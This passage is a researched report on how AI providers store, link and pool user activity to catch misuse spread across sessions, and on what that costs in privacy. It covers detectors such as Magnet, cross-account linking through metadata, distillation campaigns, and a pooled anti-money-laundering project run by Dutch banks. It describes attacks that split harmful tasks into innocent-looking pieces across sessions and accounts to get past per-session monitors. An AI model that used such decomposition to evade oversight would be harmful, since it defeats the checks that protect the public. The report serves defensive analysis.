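# Privacy costs of linking and pooling user activity to detect AI misuse

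## Why misuse detection needs connected data, and what that exposes

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, monitor their customers' use for fraud, hacking, weapons research and other activity that their terms forbid. They do most of this with classifiers, which are automated systems that score how harmful a request or its answer looks. This works when the harm is contained in a single request. But some of the misuse that worries providers most is spread across several requests, and to find it a provider has to store its customers' activity for a while and link it. Nearly all of that activity comes from people who have done nothing wrong. How much this improves detection, and how much it reduces privacy, depends on what the provider keeps, for how long, and who can read it.

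Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A security researcher might ask any one of these questions for routine work, but together they suggest that someone is preparing a break-in.

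Houze's example is an illustration from a product introduction, but real cases exist. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world (an agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using other software). They divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions (a session is one conversation or agent run, including its requests and responses).

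Distributed misuse is harmful activity spread over several requests, sessions or accounts, each of which may look harmless alone. Brown and colleagues tested how well an ordinary monitor detects it. They had AI agents attempt hacking exercises and gave the transcripts to a language model that scored one session at a time. This monitor caught essentially every attempt when the agent split the task into steps within one session, but only about 20% when the steps were spread across separate accounts.

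That gap probably overstates the problem. Another of the team's tests counted a campaign as caught once the monitor refused any one of its pieces. The one-session monitor stopped 55% of campaigns in that test, so individual pieces often do show signs of misuse. A group-level detector, a classifier that judges a set of connected sessions instead of one request, stopped 65.8% at the same rate of false alarms. But the team used simulated traffic and a small monitoring model, so neither figure is an estimate for a real provider.

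### What a provider can see at each level

A provider can look for misuse at six levels, and each step up requires more data about more people.

| Level | What first becomes visible | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An openly harmful question | One prompt and its answer, while the system processes them |
| Session | Rewordings of a refused request; a sudden turn towards dangerous topics | The conversation so far |
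| Account | A plan that unfolds over days or weeks; persistent probing of the safeguards | Records that outlast the session, tied to an account |
| Organisation | A stolen login or key whose use departs from the customer's habits | The traffic of all the customer's users, with enough history to know what is normal |
| All customers | One operation behind many accounts | Activity from every customer in one searchable body, and often sign-up or payment details |
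| Several companies | An operation that uses more than one provider | Account details, patterns or findings from other companies |

The first two levels need very little storage. A model must process the earlier turns of a conversation to reply, so a monitor can read them at the same time, and nothing has to be stored afterwards. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signals of this kind, including near-duplicates of prompts the system has already refused and rapid shifts in what the user seems to want, such as from general questions to sensitive data.

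Storage starts to matter when a detector looks at an account's activity over time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper with Brown as lead author, tested attacks that break a forbidden question into permitted ones. Detectors that look at single prompts missed these attacks, while "stateful" defences, which follow a user's stream of queries, showed some promise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder attack, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. That pattern is hard to explain innocently, even though any one of the prompts would be weak evidence of misuse.

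Monitoring an organisation's traffic can also protect that organisation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attackers who steal business customers' credentials. Anthropic finds this difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. An intruder with a valid key looks like the customer until someone compares the intruder's requests with the customer's usual activity.

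A July 2026 campaign shows why providers want to look across all their customers. The operators tried to make OpenAI's models reveal their protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as a model's internal record for working through a task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, or about four each, which is too few for any one account to stand out by volume. Even after looking at all the requests together, OpenAI was not sure whether a single actor was behind them. It also passed its findings to government channels and shared them with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

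Pooling more activity quickly brings in more bystanders. One setting of the simulation by Brown and colleagues had a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, and a real provider's traffic surely has an even higher share of innocent conversations. As innocent traffic grew, the group-level detector still outperformed the ordinary monitor, but by a smaller margin. A provider therefore cannot assume that a bigger pool will improve detection.

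### Retention, linking and pooling

Arguments about this kind of monitoring tend to conflate retention, linking and pooling. Retention means keeping prompts, responses or records derived from them after the provider has answered a request. Linking means establishing that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same person, group or operation. Pooling means combining the activity of many users, customers or companies to analyse it as one dataset.

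Retaining, linking and pooling data can each happen without the others. A provider could have a bakery chain and a dental practice among its customers. If it stores every conversation for a month in its own locked file and never compares the files, it retains data but neither links nor pools it. If it stores no conversations but notices that the same payment card pays for the bakery's account and the dentist's, and concludes that one person runs both, it is only linking. It is only pooling if its software takes all the prompts passing through in the same second, with customers' names removed, compares them to see whether the same text is arriving from many places, and then discards everything.

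A promise about one of these acts does not cover the other two. A provider that stores nothing may still pool a customer's data briefly. If it keeps records under a code instead of a name, a single good match may still be enough to identify the customer.

Catching distributed misuse usually takes some of all three. Anthropic argues that a provider cannot analyse each interaction separately and discard it immediately, because detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time" and correlating it across accounts. Anthropic was defending a storage rule that many of its customers found hard to accept, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the core of its argument is hard to dispute, because if the two halves of an attack arrive a week apart, the provider can only connect them by keeping some information about the first until the second arrives.

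The stored record could be a risk score, a short summary, or a string of numbers that places texts on similar topics close together. It need not contain the full text, sit on the provider's servers, or be readable by the provider's staff. Much of the technical disagreement is about how little a provider can keep and still detect misuse.

### Why model activity is unusually revealing

People give an AI model more information than a phone company's records or a search engine's log would hold, because the model works better with more context. Phone records show who called whom and when, and search logs hold mostly short queries. People using an AI model explain their circumstances in free text, including why they want what they are asking for. They also paste in whole documents, such as a contract, a medical letter or a colleague's performance review, which often concern other people.

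Exposure is more serious when the data comes from businesses. The Indian newspaper Business Standard points out that a coding assistant may receive a company's proprietary source code, while a financial application may receive internal forecasts and a healthcare system may receive sensitive records. Source code can show a thief how a product works and sometimes where its defences are weak. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions similar customer data, including financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research.

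Agents add a kind of record that hardly existed before. An agent works through tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as to open a file, search a mailbox or run a program. The session contains both the instructions and the results, so it may hold the contents of files that the user never read, let alone chose to share. A month of agent session logs from one company could amount to a partial copy of its internal systems, with notes on what each part is for.

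### Five kinds of cost

Connecting such records can harm people in at least five ways.

- People outside the conversation get to read it, whether they are the provider's staff, a court or a thief. OpenAI, for example, removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", so a court order can keep a conversation in existence after the customer expected it to be gone.
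- Someone works out from the combined record a fact that no single session reveals. As a hypothetical case, a woman asks one week how long an employer must hold a job open, another week about the side effects of a drug, and later how to word a will; together the sessions point to an illness that she has mentioned in none of them.
- The provider, or a later owner of the data, uses it for another purpose. A log that exists to catch hackers would also make good training material, which is presumably why Anthropic insisted, when it explained its storage rule, that it never trains on business customers' data without explicit permission.
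- The detector flags innocent users. The group-level detector in the test by Brown and colleagues wrongly refused something in 1.47% of innocent conversations at the setting mentioned above, which would come to 14,700 in every million.
- Someone breaks a duty of confidence to a third party. If a lawyer pastes a client's letter into a prompt and a reviewer at the provider opens it, the client, who may never have used an AI system, loses a protection that the lawyer had promised.

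The inferences about the woman's illness and Houze's hacker both combine remarks from different days to reach a conclusion the writer did not state. A provider that can make the inference about the hacker can also make the one about the illness, and only rules or technical limits on what the system reports can allow the first inference without the second.

A remedy for one privacy problem can also make another worse. Storing data for less time leaves less for a court or a thief to obtain, but does little for a user the detector has already flagged. Human review helps that user, and Anthropic accepts that it adds value by clearing false alarms, but it requires someone to look at the user's activity. Many of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they told the company that the reviewer needed to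 be one of their own staff.

### The usual arrangement before 2026

Before 2026, providers mostly offered business customers single-request classifiers and short logs. The classifiers scored each request as it came in, and the provider could use the logs, which typically lasted about a month, to investigate suspected abuse. Customers with sensitive data could ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual promise that the provider would not store their prompts and responses after processing them.

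ZDR was never available to everyone. Anthropic has to approve each arrangement, which by default covers only the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model, and products that use the customer's API key. OpenAI likewise limits ZDR to eligible API customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that people on ordinary ChatGPT plans, free or paid, do not get it. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all customer content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer use features that store data for other reasons.

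Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still allow some retention. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic may store content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are derived from prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Google's terms depend on the feature. According to Business Standard, Google may store certain derived queries for up to three days when a customer connects Gemini models to Google Search, and may store prompts and outputs for 30 days when a customer connects them to Google Maps.

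Detection was weakest when misuse was visible only across several requests. Where a provider had logs, its investigators could connect sessions after the fact, as Anthropic did in 2025. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), they had almost no records to review, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safety checks compatible with ZDR evaluated each interaction individually. An attacker who stole such a customer's key would have had the same protection from scrutiny as the customer. In response, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its strongest models since June 2026. Both companies have since announced another response, in which the customer holds the monitoring records.

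## Research detectors that follow a user across sessions

To judge a user over weeks instead of one session at a time, a provider has to decide what to remember about that user. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose remembering only a checklist of the potentially harmful things a model has already produced for the account. Other researchers would keep each user's most suspicious prompts, or a searchable bank of everyone's past queries. These detectors mostly did better than checks of single requests or sessions. But the researchers used small or artificial test sets, and it is hard to tell from their results how many innocent people a real provider would flag.

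### Magnet's checklist

Magnet depends on a list that experts write in advance. They break each kind of attack that worries them into the parts an attacker would need. Isak and Dressman give the example of phishing, which needs a form that captures login details, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. They call each part a capability, meaning something a model has produced that a person could combine with other parts into something harmful. The detector then works in four steps.

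1. For each session, Magnet sends the model's outputs, without the user's prompts, to a second language model.
2. The second model goes down the list and returns a 1 for every capability that the outputs demonstrate and a 0 for every other one.
3. Magnet merges this row of ones and zeros into the row it already holds for the user ID. A capability that was 1 in any session stays 1 for good.
4. Magnet compares the merged row with the parts that each attack requires, and flags the user once the row covers a set fraction of any one attack. The provider chooses the fraction.

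Suppose the list has only the three phishing parts, in the order above. On Monday a user gets an email template, which gives the row 0-1-0, and on Thursday a login form, which gives 1-0-0. The merged row is 1-1-0. If the provider has set the fraction at two thirds, Magnet flags the user, and a reviewer can see which two of the three parts the user has. Magnet would still flag the user if there were a hundred sessions about recipes in between.

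A freelance web developer who builds a login page for one client and a newsletter for another would end up with the same row. Because a 1 never turns back into a 0, a busy innocent account can only move closer to the threshold. When Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories, Magnet's accuracy held roughly steady. That is evidence that an attacker's harmless activity doesn't hide the attack, but it doesn't show how often a long innocent history completes an attack's list by accident.

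The researchers look at outputs rather than prompts because a user can give a prompt an innocent explanation, while the output is what the user obtained. They keep a row of capabilities instead of a single risk score because a harmless-looking part may become significant only when the others appear. A detector that scores each session and discards the content has to judge that part before the others have appeared.

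### Magnet's test results

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. The harmful ones came from their own AI agents, which used nine models to attempt phishing and making an incendiary device. A language model scored how much of each task the agents had completed, with 50% as the threshold for success. To balance the set, the researchers added failed attack attempts and real conversations from WildChat-1M, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

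They compared Magnet with two other detectors, using the same language model in all three. One judged each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages in the user's history closest in meaning to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together. In the table, recall is the share of harmful scenarios a detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms in 168 harmless scenarios (inferred) |
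|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% (inferred) | 6 |

The last column is reconstructed because Isak and Dressman give no false-alarm rate. Their percentages fit an even split into 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, with Magnet catching 126 attacks and flagging 6 harmless scenarios. If that is right, Magnet's false-alarm rate was 3.6%, and it caught five more attacks than the compressed history did. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and the checklist added much less.

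Magnet's 95% precision was measured on a test set that was half harmful, so it doesn't give the chance that a flagged customer is guilty. If its 3.6% false positive rate also held for a million innocent accounts, Magnet would flag about 36,000 of them. The true number could be much lower, because six false positives are too few to estimate a rate well, and because the harmless cases presumably included the failed attacks, which are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary conversations.

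### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Monitors kept a memory for each user before Magnet. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the June 2025 benchmark paper mentioned earlier, presents a "stateful" monitor of this kind. A classifier scores each prompt as it arrives, and a buffer holds the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts. A language model then reads those 30 together and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the monitor denies the user's later requests.

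The team tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries each. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judging model was Llama-3-70B, a fairly large open model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller safety classifier. The gain depended heavily on how well the judging model could reason about a collection of prompts. False alarms also rose significantly for every classifier when harmful prompts were a small share of the user's history.

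The buffer did better than keeping only the most recent prompts, because recent harmless activity can push out older evidence. Keeping everything can also hurt detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), the source of the compression method that Isak and Dressman tested, compared a buffer of 50 fragments with a language model that read the full log. On a harder test set, in which the attacks were visible only across sessions, the full-log detector lost about half its recall, even though the log fit easily within the model's context window. The buffer performed well on both test sets.

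This suggests that a provider can discard most of a user's history without losing detection, which is encouraging for privacy. The experiment is small, though, with 54 scenarios per test set and models from one family. Azarafrooz warns that the scores do not support claims about rates in real traffic, and reports false alarms on realistic look-alikes separately from those on plainly harmless activity. The same separation would have been useful in the Magnet test.

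Detectors that follow an account depend on linking. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that an effective defence needs additional evidence or constraints when identities cannot be linked.

### Searching everyone's past queries

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, instead group queries by their apparent purpose, regardless of who sent them. In their defence, called retrieve-then-classify, the provider stores past queries, and a small model turns each query into an embedding, a string of numbers that places texts on similar topics close together. When a new query arrives, the system retrieves the stored queries with the closest embeddings. A guardrail, here a general language model instructed to judge safety, reads the new and retrieved queries together, infers what task they might serve,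 and labels it harmful or benign.

A detector needs to link queries by purpose, which similarity of topic doesn't fully capture. Someone building a robot may ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and those questions share little vocabulary. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their retriever, a model with only 22 million parameters, on groups of queries that served the same purpose. It learned to place them together even when their wording differed.

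The system recognised 49.5% of harmful cases on reworded test queries when it used one neighbour and Llama-3.1-8B as the guardrail. Using five neighbours raised that to 76.5%, with a precision of 91.2%. The same retriever without the special training reached 68.9%, so the training added about eight points. A larger guardrail, Qwen3-14B, recognised only 58.5%, but a higher share of its alarms were correct.

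The team also hid 2,005 test queries among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, and the closest match served the same purpose in 95.7% of cases. When they added five similar-looking queries with other purposes for each test query, the figure dropped to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, harmful queries got a correct first match only 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the retriever. The similar-looking queries were the main difficulty, and the number of unrelated ones mattered much less.

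The system is most likely to mistake innocent users for attackers when they work in the same field, as chemists and security engineers may, because their queries are the most similar. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it may block benign users by combining unrelated past queries into an apparently harmful purpose. A person can also look suspicious partly because of what strangers asked. The WildChat test measured only whether the system found the right neighbours, so it gives no false-alarm rate for real users.

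### Base rates and repeated false flags

An invented example shows why accumulating evidence by account helps and how it can fail. A provider has 1,000,000 benign accounts and 100 harmful ones, each with 20 sessions. Its classifier flags each session with probability 0.01 for benign accounts and 0.30 for harmful ones.

If the provider judges each session on its own, benign accounts produce 200,000 flags and harmful accounts produce 600. About 0.3% of flagged sessions are harmful, so reviewers would have to read more than 300 innocent sessions for every harmful one.

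Now suppose the provider acts only on accounts with four or more flags. If each session's flag is independent of the others, the chance that an account reaches four is 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3), where P(k) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k) is the chance of exactly k flags in 20 sessions and p is the chance of a flag in one session. This chance is 0.893 for a harmful account and about 0.000043 for a benign one. The provider acts on about 89 harmful accounts and 43 benign ones, a precision of 68%.

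This also improves privacy in one respect, because reviewers would open 2,640 sessions from 132 accounts instead of 200,600 flagged sessions. But the provider has to keep a running count of flags for more than a million accounts.

But suppose 1,000 of the benign accounts belong to security researchers, whose normal work sets off the classifier in 20% of their sessions. Each of them has a 59% chance of reaching four flags, so the provider catches about 590 more innocent accounts, and precision falls to about 12%. The average flag rate across all benign sessions rises only from 1% to 1.02%, so a provider that tracked only that average would not notice the problem.

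The first calculation assumed that false flags were independent and that every innocent user had the same small chance of being flagged in every session. But false flags often have a cause that persists across sessions, such as the user's job. Counting over more sessions averages out random flags, but flags with a persistent cause make an innocent account look worse the longer the provider watches.

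Raising the threshold only partly helps. At eight flags, about 32 researchers and 23 harmful accounts remain above the threshold, a precision of 42%, but the provider misses 77 of the 100 harmful accounts. Assuming that all harmful accounts set off the classifier at the same rate also inflates the detection figure. If half of them set it off in 55% of sessions and the other half in 5%, the average is still 30%, but with the original threshold of four the provider catches about 51 of them instead of 89.

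Real detectors are likely to have this problem with security work. Brown and colleagues told the judging model in their 2026 group-level detector, described earlier, that its policy "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work".

### Text, embeddings or scores

The detectors differ greatly in what data they need to keep. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use no account information. They match requests by embedding alone, and use a second embedding model to avoid mixing up innocent people who happen to discuss the same topic. They report a recall above 76% and a false-positive rate below 0.2% on a large dataset that they assembled from existing ones and split into fragments with language models. A rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 false alarms per million innocent requests.

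| Detector | How it groups activity | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | By user ID | A row of ones and zeros for each user |
| 2025 buffer | By account | The text and scores of up to 30 prompts per user |
| Retrieve-then-classify | By apparent purpose, across all users | The text and embeddings of past queries |
| 2026 monitor | By similarity, across all accounts | Embeddings, suspicion scores and clipped pieces of transcripts |
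| TwinGate | By apparent purpose, without account data | Embeddings of past requests |

Magnet comes closest to working without stored text. Once the second model has filled in the row for a session, the provider could delete the conversation and the detector would still work. The 2025 buffer also lets a provider delete most of a heavy user's history, but it holds every prompt from a user who has sent 30 or fewer. Retrieve-then-classify could search with embeddings alone, but the guardrail has to read the neighbouring queries, so the provider has to keep their text.

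It is mostly unclear how long the records have to last. Magnet's rows never expire, the 2025 test measured history in queries rather than days, and Liao and colleagues leave the retention policy to whoever deploys their system. In the invented example, a short record would miss many harmful accounts. With only five sessions per account on record, a threshold of two flags would catch about 47 of the 100 harmful accounts, along with about 980 benign ones, before counting any security researchers.

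Keeping records longer can also make a detector worse. Testers who attacked the 2026 monitor for two months found that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious items. An expiry date might also have helped, and it would have protected privacy.

Derived records can therefore be enough to raise an alarm, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the alarm is right. In the invented example, a count of flags cannot separate the 590 researchers from the 89 harmful accounts, because both groups have four or more. Someone has to look at what the users were doing, or ask them. If the provider has deleted the text, an innocent user who wants to appeal has lost the best evidence in their favour. A provider that stores only Magnet's rows also cannot check old sessions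 when experts add a new attack to the list.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep text for a short time and rows or counts for longer. Reviewers could then read a flagged account's recent sessions but could not check the older entries against the original text. That would be a real loss because these detectors are meant for cases where evidence builds up slowly, and the tests so far do not measure how large the loss would be.

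Derived records are sensitive too. A row showing that a named customer holds two of the three parts of a phishing attack is close to an accusation, and it is easier to search and share than the conversations behind it. Embeddings are designed to preserve meaning, so anyone with a stored embedding and the model that made it can guess a sentence and check how closely it matches. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which describes a detector of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, recommends encrypting detection results, restricting access to them and keeping them only as long as the monitoring requires. It also warns against using the results to judge individual users.

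That last warning is in tension with one of Isak and Dressman's plans. They suggest that Magnet's method could track a user's state of mind over time, so that a provider could step in early when delusional beliefs or a crisis develop. This is meant to help users, but it would create a mental-health record for each of them, using the same software as the misuse detector with a different list.

### Privacy and the missing production logs

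Liao and colleagues are the most open about the privacy drawbacks of their design. They write that deploying it would mean retaining and searching sensitive histories across sessions, and they list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the unresolved concerns. For these and other reasons, they present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage rather than a finished defence. Isak and Dressman list the narrow range of harms, the small number of runs and the scoring rules as limitations, but do not mention privacy among them. In the 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that providers may want stronger identity or payment checks to make such detectors more useful. These checks would give providers more information about every customer.

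None of this research establishes how common distributed misuse is. Liao and colleagues note that estimating it would require privacy-sensitive production logs, which they do not have. WildChat supplies realistic background conversations, but a provider cannot use it to determine how many of its own customers are spreading an attack over several sessions.

The missing number strongly affects precision. In the invented example without the security researchers, a provider with 10 harmful accounts instead of 100 would flag about 9 of them and the same 43 benign accounts, so precision would fall from 68% to 17%. The same detector could therefore be worth the loss of privacy at one company but not at another. Providers could estimate the missing number from their own logs and publish it without releasing any conversations, but they would first have to retain and link the activity whose collection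 the estimate is supposed to justify.

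## Linking fraudulent accounts and sharing indicators between companies

An attacker can open more accounts to evade a detector that follows a single account. Providers respond by linking accounts through metadata, which is information about a request other than its text, such as the network address it came from, the time it arrived and the card used to pay for it. Linking accounts this way can group innocent people with attackers and reveal who a user is, even though it sounds less intrusive than reading prompts. A company that shares its findings with other companies also spreads any mistakes in them.

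### Anthropic's distillation cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to three Chinese AI developers. According to the post, the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. They aimed to distill Claude, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic considers these campaigns a breach of its terms and regional restrictions, since it does not sell Claude in China.

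| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, traces of the infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

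Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. The individual prompts could look ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and transparent reasoning, which plenty of real analysts might write. Anthropic argues that the purpose becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

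Anthropic relied on both prompt content and metadata. The structure and subject of the prompts suggested what the accounts were for, and the metadata helped link the accounts to one another and to a particular developer.

Linking was most clearly useful in the MiniMax case, because Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic had examined each account separately, the shift would have looked like many customers trying a new product.

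All of this comes from Anthropic. The company says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But it did not publish the underlying records or say how many accounts it had linked by mistake. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these developers and cites the campaigns in arguing for US export controls on chips.

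### How metadata links accounts

Linking accounts by metadata mostly means comparing fields, so nobody has to read a conversation. A provider can record the account, time and network address of each request, and its billing system records each account's payment method. Software then looks for accounts that share an address or a card, or that start and stop at the same times. The provider can replace addresses and card numbers with codes before the comparison, so that its staff can see that two accounts match without seeing the address or card number itself.

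A single shared detail is weak evidence, so providers look for several. Suppose 100 fraudulent accounts and 900 innocent ones connect through the same proxy service, which passes on its customers' requests from its own network addresses. Linking accounts by address produces a group of 1,000, of which 10% are fraudulent. If the provider also requires a shared payment card, and only 18 of the innocent accounts share one with a fraudulent account, the group shrinks to 118, of which about 85% are fraudulent.

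But the proxy service may also be a reseller that pays for all 1,000 accounts with the same few cards. In that case, the second clue doesn't narrow the group below 1,000, because the reseller is the reason for both clues.

The campaigns against Claude involved resellers of this kind. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers may have known they were bypassing Anthropic's regional restrictions, but that is a much smaller offence than copying a model. Anthropic does not say how many there were, or whether they lost access when it banned accounts.

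People who have never used a reseller can have the same problem. An office, a university or a mobile network may put hundreds of users behind one IP address. Links can also form chains. Suppose a nurse and a colleague both log in from their hospital's IP address. The colleague pays for his son's account, and the son logs in at a university where someone else runs a fraudulent account. Software that joins every pair of accounts with something in common would put the nurse in the same group as the fraudster, three links away.

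A provider can reduce these errors by ignoring addresses that many people use, or by requiring two clues that are unlikely to have the same innocent cause. Either rule would also make it miss some real connections, particularly when attackers work from a shared address.

### When metadata identifies a person

Metadata can also reveal who is behind an account. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata. It did not name the researchers or say which metadata fields it used.

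Few people would object to investigating fraudulent accounts, but a provider may hold the same kinds of metadata for all its customers. Suppose a teacher opens an account under a false name to ask about her drinking. She uses the same card and home internet connection for her work account, which is in her real name. Software could match the two accounts without anyone reading her conversations, and anyone who later opened the private ones would know they were hers.

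Zero data retention does not necessarily prevent this, because a provider could honour it in full and still record when each request arrived and from where. Even without the text of the requests, these records can show when a customer's employees work and when a project becomes urgent.

Anthropic has also responded to the campaigns by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and researchers presumably now have to prove more about themselves.

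### What AI companies share with each other

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI labs, cloud providers and relevant authorities. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get round OpenAI's access restrictions and harvest its models' outputs.

The Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign, was already a channel for this purpose by April. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, 6 April 2026) reports that the three companies, which founded the forum with Microsoft in 2023, were sharing information through it to detect distillation. The evidence for Google's participation comes from the article's unnamed sources, described as people familiar with the matter. The companies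 also have a commercial motive, since US officials estimate that the copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

Anthropic does not say what its indicators contain. In computer security, an indicator is usually a detail that the recipient can search for in its own records. Sharing an indicator is very different from handing over full records, and some forms of sharing fall between the two.

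| What a company passes on | Invented example | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator | A network address, or the wording of a repeated prompt | Someone using this detail is under suspicion |
| A finding | "These accounts belong to one developer" | A conclusion about particular users, but not everything behind it |
| User records | A month of requests from all accounts | What each user did, including innocent ones |

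Suppose one company sends another a suspicious network address. The recipient searches its own logs, finds six accounts that used the address, and investigates them. The sender has revealed one detail and learned nothing about the recipient's customers. If the recipient replies that it has seen the same people, it also discloses some information about its users. Anthropic received such replies when industry partners corroborated some of its attributions.

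Sharing an indicator can harm innocent people. If the indicator is a university's internet address, each company that receives it may start to suspect the students there, possibly without knowing how weak the original evidence was. If three companies reject a student because of that one indicator, the student will find it hard to discover where the mistake began. Replacing the address with a code gives limited protection. The older and still common form of internet address allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, so if the companies use a standard coding method without a secret key, the recipient can encode every possible address and see which one matches.

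An expiry date and a note on the strength of the evidence would reduce the harm, because people change addresses and resellers change customers.

Indicators are also limited because somebody must notice an operation before there are any to share. If an attacker sends four harmless-looking requests to each of five companies, all five may have nothing to share. To find that attack, the companies would have to pool their records before they knew what they were looking for. The sharing that Anthropic and OpenAI describe does not go that far, but five Dutch banks did something close to it with payments.

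### The Dutch banks' experiment with pooled records

ING, Rabobank, ABN AMRO, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) on 10 July 2020 to look for money laundering across their combined payments. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly. Criminals often use several banks, so each bank may see only an unremarkable part of a scheme.

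AML Intelligence (2021) describes how the banks pseudonymised and combined the data, and *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (Couvée, 2020) describes the plan for handling alerts. Together, the two sources describe four steps.

1. Each bank pseudonymises its customer data, which means replacing direct identifiers with codes that someone can still connect to a customer, and regularly sends the result to TMNL.
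2. TMNL links the data from the different banks and looks for unusual patterns, such as large cash deposits or frequent transfers to countries prone to illicit finance.
3. When it finds one, it alerts every bank in the payment chain, but tells each bank only about its own customers.
4. Each bank investigates separately and decides whether to report the case to the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the government office that analyses such reports.

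The codes can hide names from TMNL's analysts, but they cannot be random, because TMNL has to match a payment leaving one bank to the same payment arriving at another, and a bank that receives an alert has to be able to find the customer. So the data stay linked to real people and companies throughout.

Under the plan, the banks would not tell TMNL how their investigations ended, because they wanted to comply with EU privacy rules and avoid tipping off suspects. This would keep one bank's suspicions from becoming a common blacklist, but TMNL would not learn from the investigations which of its alerts had been right. Couvée reports an exception that would let compliance officers from the five banks share the names of legal entities suspected of taking part in a larger criminal scheme.

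The most specific result comes from a pilot before TMNL was founded, in which the banks analysed one year of combined data. Jeroen Rijpkema, the project's programme manager, told Couvée that this had brought to light schemes nobody had known about. In some of them, smugglers used importers of Latin American fruit and vegetables to get cocaine into the Netherlands. Siegers, who was TMNL's chief executive, also writes in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* that TMNL's purpose was to look for patterns that individual banks cannot see.

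The cocaine example makes it plausible that pooling found something new. But it comes from the people who ran the project, and Rijpkema did not say how many schemes there were, how many innocent importers the analysis flagged, or whether any case led to a conviction. A comparison with the banks' own systems would have been especially useful because, according to Couvée, most banks relied on rules whose alerts were false 95% of the time.

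### The data-protection authority's objection

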